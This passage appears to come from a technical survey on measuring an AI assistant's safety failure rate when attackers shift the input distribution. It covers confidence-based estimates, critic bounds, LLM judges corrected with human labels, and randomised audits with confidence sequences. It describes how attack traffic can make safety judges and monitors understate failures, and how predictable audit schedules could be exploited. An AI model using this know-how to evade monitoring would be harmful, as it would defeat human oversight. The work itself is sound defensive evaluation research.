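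*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) examined whether uncertainty estimates can reveal attacks, using four models designed to produce such estimates. One model's detection score reached 97.1% on images of handwritten digits, but on another dataset three of the four models scored about 31% against the largest alterations. With equal numbers of attacked and original inputs, guessing would score 50%, and a score of roughly 31% results when nearly every attacked input gets a lower uncertainty estimate than the originals. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an attack that needs no correct labels and makes confidence scores rank wrong answers above right ones more often than not.

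### Finer groups and separate calibration

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Aries*, divided inputs into more than two groups. They ran a classifier 50 times on each input with random parts of the network switched off, and recorded how often it gave its most common answer. Inputs with similar agreement went into the same group, or bucket. Their method, also called Aries, averages two estimates of accuracy:

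A1 = Σ Q(g) × (accuracy in bucket g under P)

A2 = (overall accuracy under P) × Q(top) / P(top),

where the top bucket holds the most consistent answers.

On two image datasets with 13 kinds of alteration, such as added brightness, the estimates were off by between 0.03 and 2.60 percentage points. The evidence for the underlying assumption, that accuracy within a bucket stays the same on new data, is weaker. Hu and colleagues checked it by splitting a test set at random and comparing the halves. Random halves come from the same distribution, so their accuracies within each bucket would match whether or not the assumption holds under a shift.

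Hu and colleagues concede that adversarial inputs could be a problem for Aries, but did not test any. Suppose 80% of labelled inputs are in the top bucket, and the classifier's accuracy is 98% there and 90% overall. If attackers send only inputs that the classifier gets wrong in the same way every time, all of them fall in the top bucket. By the Aries formulas, A1 is then 98%, A2 is 90% × 100/80 = 112.5%, and the reported accuracy is 105%.

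Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) improved the calibration in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* by adjusting confidence separately for each class and combining several confidence scores. This reduced estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks. They focused mainly on changes in how images are acquired, such as a hospital using a different scanner. Adjusting each class separately might help if attackers only sent more prompts of one class. But the adjustments come from labelled data under P, so they cannot correct for attackers who select inputs within a class that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

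### Bounding the error with a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, tried to find an upper bound on the error instead of a best guess. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the model under evaluation on P and disagree with it on Q. Let h be the model, c the critic, and D_P(h, c) the share of inputs from P on which they give different labels. The disagreement discrepancy is

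Δ(h, c) = D_Q(h, c) − D_P(h, c).

Now let y* be the rule that gives every input its true label. Disagreeing with y* means making an error, so

Err_Q(h) = Err_P(h) + Δ(h, y*).

The evaluator cannot compute Δ(h, y*) without labels from Q. Rosenfeld and Garg's key assumption is that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large:

Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, c).

Their theorem then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

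Err_Q(h) ≤ Err_P(h) + Δ(h, c) + √[(n_P + 4n_Q) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_P n_Q)].

The error and the discrepancy on the right-hand side are measured on n_P labelled and n_Q unlabelled inputs that were not used to train the critic. The square-root term allows for sampling error.

Suppose the filter is wrong about 5% of 3,000 labelled prompts. The critic disagrees with it on 3% of the labelled prompts and on 33% of 10,000 new ones, so the discrepancy is 30 percentage points. With δ at 1%, the allowance for sampling error is 5.7 points, and the upper bound on the filter's error rate on the new prompts is 40.7%.

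An unrestricted critic could disagree with the model on almost every new input, which would make the bound useless. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore use linear critics, which can only take weighted sums of the model's final scores or of its internal representation of the input. They reason that if every simple rule that fits the labelled data implies a low error on Q, the error probably is low, because otherwise the true rule would have to be very complicated. Their bound applies to only one model, whereas the earlier bound with λ and d covers every classifier in a class and is usually much looser.

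Δ(h, y*) is the true rise in the error rate, so assuming that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large amounts to assuming that the bound holds. Rosenfeld and Garg say that the assumption and the bound are equivalent apart from sampling error. The case for the assumption therefore rests largely on how often the bound has held in tests.

### Results on natural shifts

The bound held in almost every test Rosenfeld and Garg ran on 11 image datasets. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and true error, and the coverage, which is the share of cases where the true error did not exceed the estimate. The table leaves out models with domain-adversarial training, which is a special case.

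| Method | Average gap, percentage points | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% |
| Bound, critic uses final scores | 15.0 | 99% |
| Bound, critic uses internal representation | 28.1 | 100% |

ATC's estimate was at least as high as the true error in only 30% of cases. ATC is not meant to be an upper bound, so it need not reach 99% coverage, but an estimate equally likely to be too high or too low would reach about 50%. ATC understated the error by more when the true error was large. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried adjusting the other methods to raise their coverage. The adjusted methods came fairly close to their target coverage, but their average gap from the true error became larger than the bound's.

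Part of the bound's coverage comes from the allowance for sampling error, which is at least 18 percentage points for the test sets that contain only 68 images. Without the allowance, the average gap of the version that uses final scores shrank to 8.3 points, but coverage fell to 76%, so the critic's discrepancy alone was evidently not always large enough.

Domain-adversarial training makes inputs from P and Q look alike in the model's internal representation. Despite the name, it involves no attacker. For models with this training, coverage fell to 75% when the critic used the final scores. Rosenfeld and Garg explain why. Someone could use the critic to tell P from Q by guessing Q whenever it disagrees with the model and P whenever it agrees. With equal numbers of inputs from each, this guess is right with probability

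½ [1 − D_P(h, c)] + ½ D_Q(h, c) = [1 + Δ(h, c)] / 2.

If P and Q look alike to the critic, this probability must be close to one half, so Δ(h, c) must be close to zero. The bound is then only slightly above the old error rate, even if the true error rate on Q is much higher.

### The premise that nobody chose the data against the model

Rosenfeld and Garg defend the assumption by arguing that the true labels are fixed, and that nobody chose them or the test distribution to make this particular model fail. Truly worst-case labels would mean an accuracy of exactly 0%, and they ask in a footnote when that ever happens. This defence is reasonable when the shift comes from a new hospital, camera or season. But an attack can reduce accuracy to 0%, as it did for the unprotected classifier in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*.

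Attackers choose Q but do not change the labels. Δ(h, y*) depends on both Q and the labels, so an attacker who selects inputs because the model is wrong about them can make it as large as someone who chose the labels could.

The three-group example shows how the assumption fails. If we treat the assistant as a model that labels all its replies acceptable, each failure is a wrong label. If the critic sees only the group, it does best by predicting failures in the sensitive and borderline groups, which are more common in the attack traffic than in P. It then disagrees with the assistant on 50% of the attack traffic and 10% of P, a discrepancy of 40 percentage points. Adding the old failure rate of 0.28% gives a bound of 40.3%, before any allowance for sampling error.

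The bound holds easily for the curious students, who send the same mix of groups but fail only 2.35% of the time, but it is about 20 percentage points too low for the attackers, who fail 60% of the time.

A critic that takes more than the group as input might do better. If the attack prompts have unusual representations inside the model, the critic can disagree with the model on them while agreeing on most of P, which raises the bound. It would still miss attacks that resemble prompts the model handles correctly.

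Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, also assume that nobody chose the true labels to make the model wrong. They noticed that where P and Q overlap, training pushes the critic to both agree and disagree with the model on the same inputs. They therefore ignore disagreement in this region and assume that errors there make up no larger a share of Q than of P. This made the bound tighter on natural shifts, and it remained reliable.

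This extra assumption fits poorly when attackers pick prompts from familiar topics. In the three-group example, if a group counts as overlapping when it makes up more than 5% of both P and the attack traffic, only borderline requests contribute to the discrepancy. They make up 1% of P and 20% of the attack traffic, and the bound falls from 40.3% to 19.3%. But failures in the overlapping groups make up 0.2% of P and 47% of the attack traffic.

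### A direct test with altered images

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) tests the disagreement bound on data designed to break it and identifies a flaw in how Rosenfeld and Garg train the critic.

Training requires a smooth loss function in place of a simple count of disagreements. For an input that the model labels y, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss on Q is

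log[1 + exp(s_y − the average of the other scores)],

where s_y is the critic's score for label y. To disagree, the critic only needs one other label to score higher than y, but this loss compares y with the average of all the others. As a result, the critic can learn to agree on inputs where disagreeing would increase the discrepancy. With K labels, this happens when p(x)/q(x) is between K/(2K − 2) and 1. For ten labels, that means between 0.56 and 1, so it affects inputs that are somewhat more common under Q than under P.

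The corrected loss is

−log(1 − the critic's probability for label y),

which depends only on the probability of y and not on how the critic divides the rest among the other labels. Marchant and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the critic, minimising this loss together with the usual loss for agreement on P maximises the true discrepancy. With only two labels, K/(2K − 2) equals 1 and the old and new losses are equivalent. The correction therefore makes no difference for a filter that only distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

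On natural shifts, the corrected loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. Marchant and colleagues then created adversarial versions of the target data from eight image datasets, altering 0%, 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the images. No pixel value changed by more than 4/255 of its range. They chose the alterations to widen the gap between the bound and the true error, by making the model wrong while keeping the critic in agreement with it. They kept retraining the critic as the images changed.

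The corrected loss gave the highest discrepancy of the three losses they compared in 87.5% of cases without alterations, rising to 100% with half the images altered. It was clearly the best of the three at finding disagreement, but that doesn't mean the bound held. The detailed results cover 17 pairs of labelled and target data, and show how often the true error exceeded the bound:

| Share of images altered | Violations, original loss | Violations, corrected loss |
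|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 12.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 6 | 2 |
| 50% | at least 9 | at least 4 |

Marchant and colleagues write that their loss had the fewest violations at every level, which isn't true for the unaltered images. It did much better when they altered more of the images, but some of that success is uninformative because the corrected bound in seven of the 17 pairs was already 100% before any alteration and so couldn't be violated.

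For one version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the bound barely responded to the attack:

| Share of images altered | True error | Bound, original loss | Bound, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3% | 19.4% | 28.7% |
| 12.5% | 15.1% | 21.4% | 28.5% |
| 25% | 21.9% | 18.7% | 24.1% |
| 50% | 35.7% | 20.2% | 28.5% |

The corrected bound held up to 25% because it started nearly 20 percentage points too high. Marchant and colleagues caution against comparing individual pairs, because they ran the attack only once for each and the results are highly random. Counted across all 17 pairs, though, violations also become more common as the share of altered images grows.

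In some ways this attack was stronger than most real attacks would be. It used the evaluator's critic and was designed to make the estimate wrong, whereas most attackers only want the system to fail. But it was limited to small changes to existing images, and people writing prompts have far more freedom. Marchant and colleagues also designed the changes against the corrected loss, so an attack on the original loss might have violated that loss's bound more often.

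### Better critics and valid assumptions

Marchant and colleagues say the key assumption depends on how expressive the critic is, how good its loss function is, and how well the training works. Their correction improves the loss function. That would not help in the three-group example, because even the best critic, which we can find by hand, gives a bound 20 points too low for the attackers.

A more expressive critic can make the assumption true, but the bound becomes too loose to be useful. An unrestricted critic that takes complete inputs can disagree with the model wherever q(x) > p(x) and agree everywhere else. Its discrepancy is then the sum of q(x) − p(x) over the inputs that are more common under Q. Under covariate shift, the true rise in the error rate is Σ [q(x) − p(x)] m(x), which cannot exceed that sum because m(x) is between 0 and 1. The assumption therefore holds even if attackers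 choose Q. But hardly any long prompt occurs under both P and Q, so the sum is close to 1 and the bound is close to 100% or above it.

An evaluator has to restrict the critic to get a useful bound, but the restrictions allow attacks to go unnoticed. Rosenfeld and Garg found that even on natural shifts, giving the critic fewer dimensions of the model's representation made the bound tighter and eventually invalid. They also found that a critic with too few dimensions learns more slowly, and used this to create a score that indicates when a bound may be too tight. But the score uses only the data that trains the critic, so in the three-group example it would be the same for the students as for the attackers.

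## Automated judges corrected with human labels

For free-form replies, evaluators use an automated judge more often than confidence scores. The judge can label all five million of the developer's conversations, and evaluators then use a small number of human labels to correct for its mistakes.

### Prediction-powered inference

The best-known method of this kind is prediction-powered inference (PPI). Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed it for scientific measurements such as the share of galaxies with spiral arms. Let f equal 1 if the judge flags a reply as a failure and 0 if it doesn't. With N unlabelled replies and n labelled ones, the estimate is

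(average of f over the N unlabelled replies) + (average of L − f over the n labelled replies).

The second average is the correction. It is positive if the judge misses more failures than it wrongly flags.

If both samples come from the same distribution, the expected value of the estimate is E[f] + E[L − f] = E[L], the true failure rate. The judge's predictions cancel, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided the evaluator did not use the same labels to build the judge. For example, if the judge never flags anything, the first average is zero and the correction is the failure rate in the labelled sample.

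The judge's quality does affect the width of the 95% interval, which is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √[Var(L − f)/n + Var(f)/N].

For a judge that answers yes or no, Var(L − f) is the share of replies on which the judge and the human labels disagree, minus the square of the average difference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes this variance in terms of the judge's error rates on failing and acceptable replies. When N is in the millions, the term containing N hardly matters, and the disagreement rate determines the width.

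Suppose 1% of replies in ordinary traffic fail. The judge catches 70% of these failures and wrongly flags another 0.1% of all replies. It therefore flags 0.8% of replies and disagrees with the human labels on 0.4%. With 3,000 labels, the PPI interval is about ±0.23 percentage points, compared with ±0.36 for the labels alone. Without the judge, it would take about 7,400 labels to get an interval as narrow as PPI's.

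Angelopoulos and colleagues found savings of this kind on real data. PPI needed 189 human labels to show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, while the standard method needed 449. The saving was smaller where predictions were less informative, as in a study of income and health insurance (5,569 labels compared with 6,653). A poor judge can even make the interval wider than it would be with the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by using the data to set how heavily to rely on the predictions.

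The interval can also be too narrow when failures are rare. If the judge agrees with all 3,000 human labels, the estimated variance of L − f is zero and the interval has almost no width. But by the 3/n rule, the judge could still be missing failures in up to 0.1% of all replies. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide intervals that don't rely on the normal approximation, which are safer when disagreements are this rare.

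### Labels from one distribution and replies from another

Now suppose that the labelled replies come from P and the unlabelled ones from Q. The expected estimate is E_Q[f] + E_P[L − f], and the true failure rate is E_Q[L]. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

E_P[L − f] − E_Q[L − f].

The error is the difference between the judge's bias under P and its bias under Q. Even many missed failures add no error if they make up the same share of all replies under both.

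Attack traffic is unlikely to satisfy this condition. Suppose 60% of replies in attack traffic fail and the judge flags 25%. In ordinary traffic, human labels show a 1% failure rate and the judge flags 0.8%, so the correction is 0.2 points. Applying it to attack traffic gives an estimate of 25.2%, but the correct adjustment is 35 points. With 3,000 labels and 100,000 attack messages, the 95% interval runs from 24.8% to 25.6%, far below the true rate of 60%.

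The problem remains when attackers are a small minority. If they send 1% of all messages, the judge flags 1.04% of the combined traffic and the corrected estimate is 1.24%. The true rate is 1.59%, above the interval's upper limit of 1.47%.

Even if covariate shift holds on complete inputs, the judge's average bias changes when inputs on which it misses failures become more common.

Better use of the judge doesn't help either. PPI++ adjusts how much the estimate relies on the judge. No reliance gives 1% here and full reliance gives 25.2%, so every setting in that range gives an estimate that is far too low. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) gets shorter intervals by using the probabilities a model assigns to all possible labels instead of a single prediction. But this method also assumes that both samples share one distribution. When they don't, the shorter interval makes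 a wrong estimate look more precise.

### How judges' errors change under attack

Schwinn and colleagues' *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has the largest set of human labels on this question. They used five existing attack methods to put 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models, and collected 6,642 labels of the replies. They then tested four judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3.

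Automated judges can face three kinds of shift. Attack shift occurs because adversarial prompts can produce garbled replies unlike the harmful text in the judges' training data. Model shift comes from applying a judge to a model with a different writing style. Data shift comes from a change in topic, since subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would score 50%, the judges' average accuracy was 57% (53% in a figure caption). The effects of the shifts also depended on one another. For requests without adversarial changes, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. An evaluator therefore can't measure a judge's error separately for each attack and each model and then combine the two.

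Changing the judge's threshold did not help much. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one 48–64% of the time, depending on which attack was used on the Llama model. Combining judges did not help much either, because they tended to make the same mistakes. When exactly one of the other three judges was right about a reply, the remaining judge was right only 34–45% of the time.

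These accuracies are lower than they would be on all attack traffic, because Schwinn and colleagues asked people to label only the replies that a separate judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. This removed most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. If StrongREJECT flags 10% of all replies, and another judge is 57% accurate on those and correct on all the rest, that judge's overall accuracy is 95.7%. But if half of the flagged replies are real failures, the judge's mistakes (4.3% of all replies) are almost as common as the failures (5%).

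It is also unclear how often StrongREJECT was wrong. The paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies, but gives the percentages as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, the reverse of what the counts imply. The counts are probably right, because the paper says that replies become fewer towards the harmful end of the rating scale. If so, nearly four in five of the replies StrongREJECT flagged were false alarms.

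Because of this selection, the study also provides little evidence about failures that judges miss, which cause the error in the 25.2% example. On such failures, Schwinn and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li, Xu and others, in which optimised attacks could make judges classify every harmful output as safe. Those attacks targeted the judges directly, so people who only want the assistant to fail might affect the judges much less.

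False alarms bias the estimate upwards, and some attack methods produce many of them. One method in the study sends up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the reply that a judge scores as most harmful, which also selects for the judge's mistakes. In one comparison, this method had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had confirmed as harmful.

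In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reported attack success rate depends on the evaluator. They used Garak, an open-source tool that sends a model many known attacks and counts how many succeed. They scored the same replies with Garak's own evaluators, most of which match keywords or patterns, and with a judge based on Grok 4.1. Garak's evaluators and the judge disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories.

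Erez and colleagues then used GPT-5.2 as a reference. On the 22 unstable categories, Garak's evaluators agreed with it 72% of the time and the Grok judge agreed with it 89% of the time, although Garak's evaluators did better in four of the categories. They report that success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. This figure is an upper limit because they derive it from how often the Grok judge and GPT-5.2 disagree. The actual difference is smaller whenever false alarms and missed failures partly cancel.

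The Garak study shows that a judge's error varies greatly from one kind of attack to another, so a correction based on last month's attacks may be wrong for a new mix. The study doesn't compare judges' performance on attacks and on ordinary traffic, because all of Garak's prompts are attacks.

### Reweighting the correction

PPI has a version for covariate shift. It multiplies each labelled difference L − f by its importance weight w(x). The expected estimate is then

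E_Q[f] + E_P[w(x)(L − f)] = E_Q[f] + E_Q[L − f] = R(Q).

Angelopoulos and colleagues derive this version assuming that the weights are known and that covariate shift and overlap hold. They tested it on census data and knew the weights exactly, because they had created the shift themselves by making the unlabelled sample 80% women. Their version needed 177 labels to establish a relationship between age and income, while the standard method needed 282.

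Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, give an example closer to safety. A social media company labels comments only from certain accounts, such as those with many followers, and wants to estimate the share of problematic comments among the rest. Their estimator weights each labelled comment by the odds that a comment like it would be unlabelled. They too assume covariate shift and overlap, and need the labelling probabilities or a good enough model of them. A company that designed its own labelling scheme may know these probabilities, but *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the ratio is usually unknown in practice and has to be estimated.

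Reweighted PPI therefore brings back covariate shift and overlap, the assumptions that attackers undermine. But it has a real advantage over reweighting the labels alone. Suppose the evaluator knows only group weights, and v(x) is again an input's relative frequency within its group. The true failure rate minus the estimate is then

Σ Q(g) Cov_P(v, L − f given g).

The earlier reweighting formula used the covariance between v and L. This one uses the covariance between v and the judge's error, so attackers who select prompts the model fails on cause no bias if the judge catches those failures.

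Reweighting by topic doesn't remove the bias if attackers select failures that the judge misses. Suppose that in ordinary traffic the judge understates the failure rate by 0.1 points on everyday topics, which make up 95% of that traffic, and by 2.1 points on borderline ones. If attack traffic is split equally between the two, reweighting raises the correction from 0.2 to 1.1 points. This brings the estimate up to 26.1%, but the true rate is 60%.

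Even the correct weights would be hard to use. Missed failures make up 0.3% of ordinary replies, so the 3,000 labels include about nine of them. Their weights would have to average about 117 to produce the 35-point correction. If the evaluator clips weights at 10, the expected correction is at most three points.

### Correcting misses and false alarms separately

PPI uses only the judge's average bias, which changes when failures become more common even if the judge catches the same share of them. An older correction from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, allows for this. Let F be the share of unlabelled replies that the judge flags, s the share of failures it catches, and a the share of acceptable replies it wrongly flags. Then

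R(Q) = (F − a)/(s − a),

with s and a estimated from the labelled sample. The label-shift version of PPI uses the same idea for any number of labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to count plankton in images from 2014 with labels from 2013, when the main change was in how common plankton were.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reports that PPI is biased and the Rogan–Gladen estimator is not when s and a stay fixed but the labelled and unlabelled data have different success rates. The table shows both estimators applied to the attack traffic, with s and a measured on ordinary traffic. One column assumes the judge still catches 70% of failures, and the other assumes it catches 42%, the rate implied by the original figures of 60% and 25% if false alarms stay as rare as before.

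| Method | Judge catches 70% under attack | Judge catches 42% under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 42.0% | 25.0% |
| PPI | 42.2% | 25.2% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 60.0% | 35.6% |
| True failure rate | 60.0% | 60.0% |

About half of PPI's error in this example comes from failures becoming more common, and the other half from the judge catching a smaller share of them. The Rogan–Gladen estimator fully corrects for the first cause. However, it assumes that the judge catches the same share of failures under P and Q, which may not hold when attackers produce new kinds of failure.

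A weak judge increases the effect of any mismatch. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that errors in s and a affect the estimate in proportion to 1/(s − a). Schwinn and colleagues found an accuracy of 57% on balanced data, which corresponds to s − a = 0.14. At that value, if failures are rare, an error of one percentage point in a shifts the estimate by about seven points.

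### Whether stronger judges solve the problem

The judges that Schwinn and colleagues tested are small and several generations old, and one is based on Llama 2. The available evidence suggests that a current frontier model would do much better. Erez and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's verdicts with 200 human labels of replies to Garak's attacks and found 93% agreement.

A guaranteed accuracy would limit the damage. The judge's bias under Q can't be larger than its error rate under Q, so

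|error of PPI| ≤ |E_P[L − f]| + (judge's error rate under Q).

If the judge is wrong about 7% of attack replies and its bias on ordinary traffic is 0.2 points, the corrected estimate is off by at most 7.2 points, compared with 34.8 in the example. In the 200 labelled replies, GPT-5.2 made ten false alarms and missed four failures, so its net bias was three points, which would be good enough for many purposes.

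However, the 93% applies to a particular set of known attacks, none of them chosen to mislead GPT-5.2. One of the paper's authors supplied all 200 human labels, an average of eight for each of the 25 categories. Ten of the 14 errors were in three categories. Three of the four missed failures were in one of these, where the attacks try to draw the model into controversial topics. An attacker who concentrated on such a category could make the judge's error rate much higher than 7%.

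Developers can also create this selection themselves. Suppose attackers cause 10,000 failures and the developer blocks replies using a judge that catches 99% of them. Only 100 failures reach users, but the same judge flags none of them, so it can't measure the failures that remain. A different judge may find some, but the judges in Schwinn and colleagues' tests shared mistakes, which is a reason not to count on it.

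*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (October 2026) reduces such biases by adjusting a judge's probabilities so that they are right on average within many overlapping groups. The method bounds the bias for every group whose pattern of errors the data representation captures. This should help with known weaknesses, such as a preference for long answers. The tests used comparisons between pairs of answers instead of safety failures, and the guarantee doesn't cover an attack whose distinguishing features are missing from the representation.

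Replacing the judge with a stronger one also makes the old correction outdated, because f changes. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a check that has the current judge repeatedly score a fixed set of human-labelled items. In tests, the check detected an unannounced change from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs. But because the items never change, the check can only detect changes in the judge. If attackers start sending inputs that the same judge handles badly, its scores on the fixed items stay the same.

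## Random labelling of the inputs that arrive

The corrections for judge errors went wrong because the human labels came from ordinary traffic, while the replies to be measured came from attackers. An evaluator can avoid this mismatch by labelling a random sample of the traffic after it arrives. This method, called a random audit, needs no assumption about where the inputs came from, but it requires new labels for every period measured.

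### Treating the inputs as fixed

Say that N inputs have arrived and the assistant has answered them. L_i is 1 if the reply to input i is a failure and 0 if it isn't, whether or not anyone ever reads it. The evaluator wants the realised failure rate, the share of these particular replies that failed:

R_N = (1/N) Σ L_i.

Unlike R(Q), this quantity involves no distribution of inputs. It is a fact about one batch of traffic.

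The evaluator gives each input a probability π_i above zero and uses a random number generator to decide whether to label it. Let A_i be 1 if the draw selects input i and 0 otherwise. The estimate, known as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, is

R̂ = (1/N) Σ A_i L_i / π_i.

A failure that had one chance in 1,000 of selection counts as 1,000 failures, and every unlabelled input counts as zero. Only the A_i are random here, and each has an average of π_i, so

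E[R̂] = (1/N) Σ E[A_i] L_i / π_i = (1/N) Σ L_i = R_N.

The proof does not depend on how the inputs were produced, so the estimate would be right on average even if an adversary wrote every one of them. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) calls this kind of reasoning design-based and traces it to Fisher and Neyman. Design-based reasoning treats all the outcomes as fixed and relies only on the randomness that the investigator introduced.

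If the draws are independent, the variance of the estimate is

(1/N²) Σ L_i (1 − π_i)/π_i,

which for equal probabilities and n expected labels is roughly R_N/n. In the three-group example, attackers sent 1% of five million conversations and the true failure rate was 0.88%, but the reweighted estimate was 0.30%. A random audit with 3,000 labels would find about 26 failures, and 95% of such audits would give an estimate within about 0.34 percentage points of 0.88%. At two minutes per conversation, that takes 100 hours of reading.

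### Adding a judge's predictions

Let f_i be 1 if a judge flags reply i. The estimate becomes

(1/N) Σ f_i + (1/N) Σ A_i (L_i − f_i)/π_i.

This is prediction-powered inference with the labels drawn from the same traffic as the unlabelled replies. The judge's verdicts now cancel on average, even in attack traffic, as long as they don't depend on which replies are drawn for labelling. The judge's mistakes affect only the variance, where (L_i − f_i)² replaces L_i.

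When labels from ordinary traffic were used to correct the judge, the estimate was 1.24%, but the true rate was 1.59%. Correcting the judge with labels on 3,000 randomly chosen inputs from the combined traffic gives an audit estimate centred on 1.59%. The judge disagrees with the human label on about 0.75% of this traffic, and the estimate's margin is about 0.31 points, compared with 0.45 points using the labels alone. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) uses the same correction and describes it as standard in quality monitoring when inspections are selective but their probabilities are known and logged.

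### Inputs chosen in response to the audit

Attackers write some of their inputs as they go, and may base them on which earlier messages drew a reaction from the developer. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) describes this as a game. In each round the adversary submits an item, the sampler decides at random whether to keep it, and the adversary sees the result before submitting another.

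The estimate remains unbiased in this game. Once input i and its reply exist, the chance of selecting it is π_i whatever happened before, so

E[A_i L_i/π_i − L_i given the past and input i] = 0.

Adding these terms over all N inputs gives an expected error of zero, even though each input may depend on all the earlier draws.

For example, an attacker might use one failing prompt until the developer audits it, then switch to another, so the developer has never read the prompt currently in use. With a labelling probability of 0.0006, the attacker sends each prompt about 1,667 times on average before the developer audits it. The estimate counts each audited failure as about 1,667 failures, so it still gives the correct failure rate on average.

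The developer would still be misled about which prompts are in use. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev give an extreme example in which an adversary submits numbers between 0 and 1. The adversary goes higher after a number is added to the sample and lower after one is rejected, always staying above every number kept so far and below every number rejected. The sample then consists of exactly the smallest numbers in the whole sequence, so its median is useless as an estimate of the true median.

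A failure rate is safer because the safety rule fixes which items count as failures before the adversary starts choosing inputs. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that an adversary cannot make the sample badly misrepresent the share of items in one fixed set. Their result guarantees an error below one percentage point with 95% probability if the sample has a fixed size of about 74,000 labelled inputs. This guarantee is loose, since an ordinary calculation for inputs fixed in advance requires at most 9,600 labels. Estimating the share of traffic that consists of failures in each of 1,000 topics, all within one point at once, raises the requirement to about 212,000.

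These results hold only if the evaluator makes the draw after the input and reply are fixed, and no outsider can predict the draw. π_i can depend on the input and on past labels, but the evaluator has to set and record it before learning L_i. Auditing every 1,667th conversation makes the selection predictable, so someone who can count arrivals can send inputs that cause failures between audits.

### What a clean audit rules out

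Suppose every input has the same labelling probability π and the audit has found no failures. Each failure escapes with probability 1 − π, so the chance that the first K failures all escape is (1 − π)^K, whatever the attackers do. This falls to 5% at

K = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − π) ≈ 3/π.

With 3,000 labels from ten million inputs, π is 0.0003 and K is about 10,000. The bound on the failure rate is therefore 0.1%, the same as the 3/n rule gives for independent inputs. But this bound also holds when attackers adapt, and it holds at every moment of the audit. An evaluator who checks the results hourly has the same 5% chance of ever being wrong while the audit has found no failures.

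Ten thousand failures may be far too many. Bringing the limit down to 100 in ten million would take 300,000 clean labels, or nearly five working years of reading. If the harm comes from a single reply, the audit offers almost no protection, since it has a 0.03% chance of selecting that reply.

### Confidence sequences

After the audit finds a failure, the calculation for a clean result no longer applies. An evaluator who keeps checking the results can't rely on ordinary 95% intervals instead, because each check is another chance to be wrong. When Li repeated a standard significance test at the 5% level after every new observation, a common industry practice, the test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

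A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, that satisfies

Pr(every interval contains the true value at its time) ≥ 95%.

The evaluator can stop, continue or act on the result at any moment. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct sequences that need neither independent observations nor a constant mean, so the failure rate can move while the audit runs. For t independent outcomes of 0 or 1, one of their formulas gives a margin of

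0.85 √{[ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/0.05)]/t}.

At 3,000 labels, this margin is 3.8 percentage points, about twice the largest margin of an ordinary interval calculated once. Both margins are far too wide for estimating failure rates below 1%.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, get narrower sequences from an imaginary betting game. The idea is easy to adapt to an audit with equal probabilities. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, at every failure, bets a fraction c that the draw will miss it. The wealth changes by a factor of 1/(1 − cπ) if the draw misses the failure and (1 − c)/(1 − cπ) if it selects it. The game is fair, because

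[(1 − π) + π(1 − c)]/(1 − cπ) = 1.

A gambler in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting wealth (Ville's inequality). This bound holds even if an attacker decides when failures occur.

The evaluator knows the number of failures found, k, but not the number that occurred, K. For each possible K, the gambler's wealth would be (1 − c)^k/(1 − cπ)^K. The evaluator rules out every K for which it would be 20 or more. With c = 0.5, this leaves

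K < (ln 20 + k ln 2)/[−ln(1 − 0.5π)] ≈ (6 + 1.4k)/π.

For an audit with 3,000 expected labels and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.2%. With 26 failures it is 1.4%, compared with about 1.2% from an ordinary interval calculated once. Betting everything (c = 1) recovers the 0.1% bound for an audit with no failures, but a single failure ruins the gambler, and the method then cannot rule out any failure rate.

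### Labelling suspicious inputs more often

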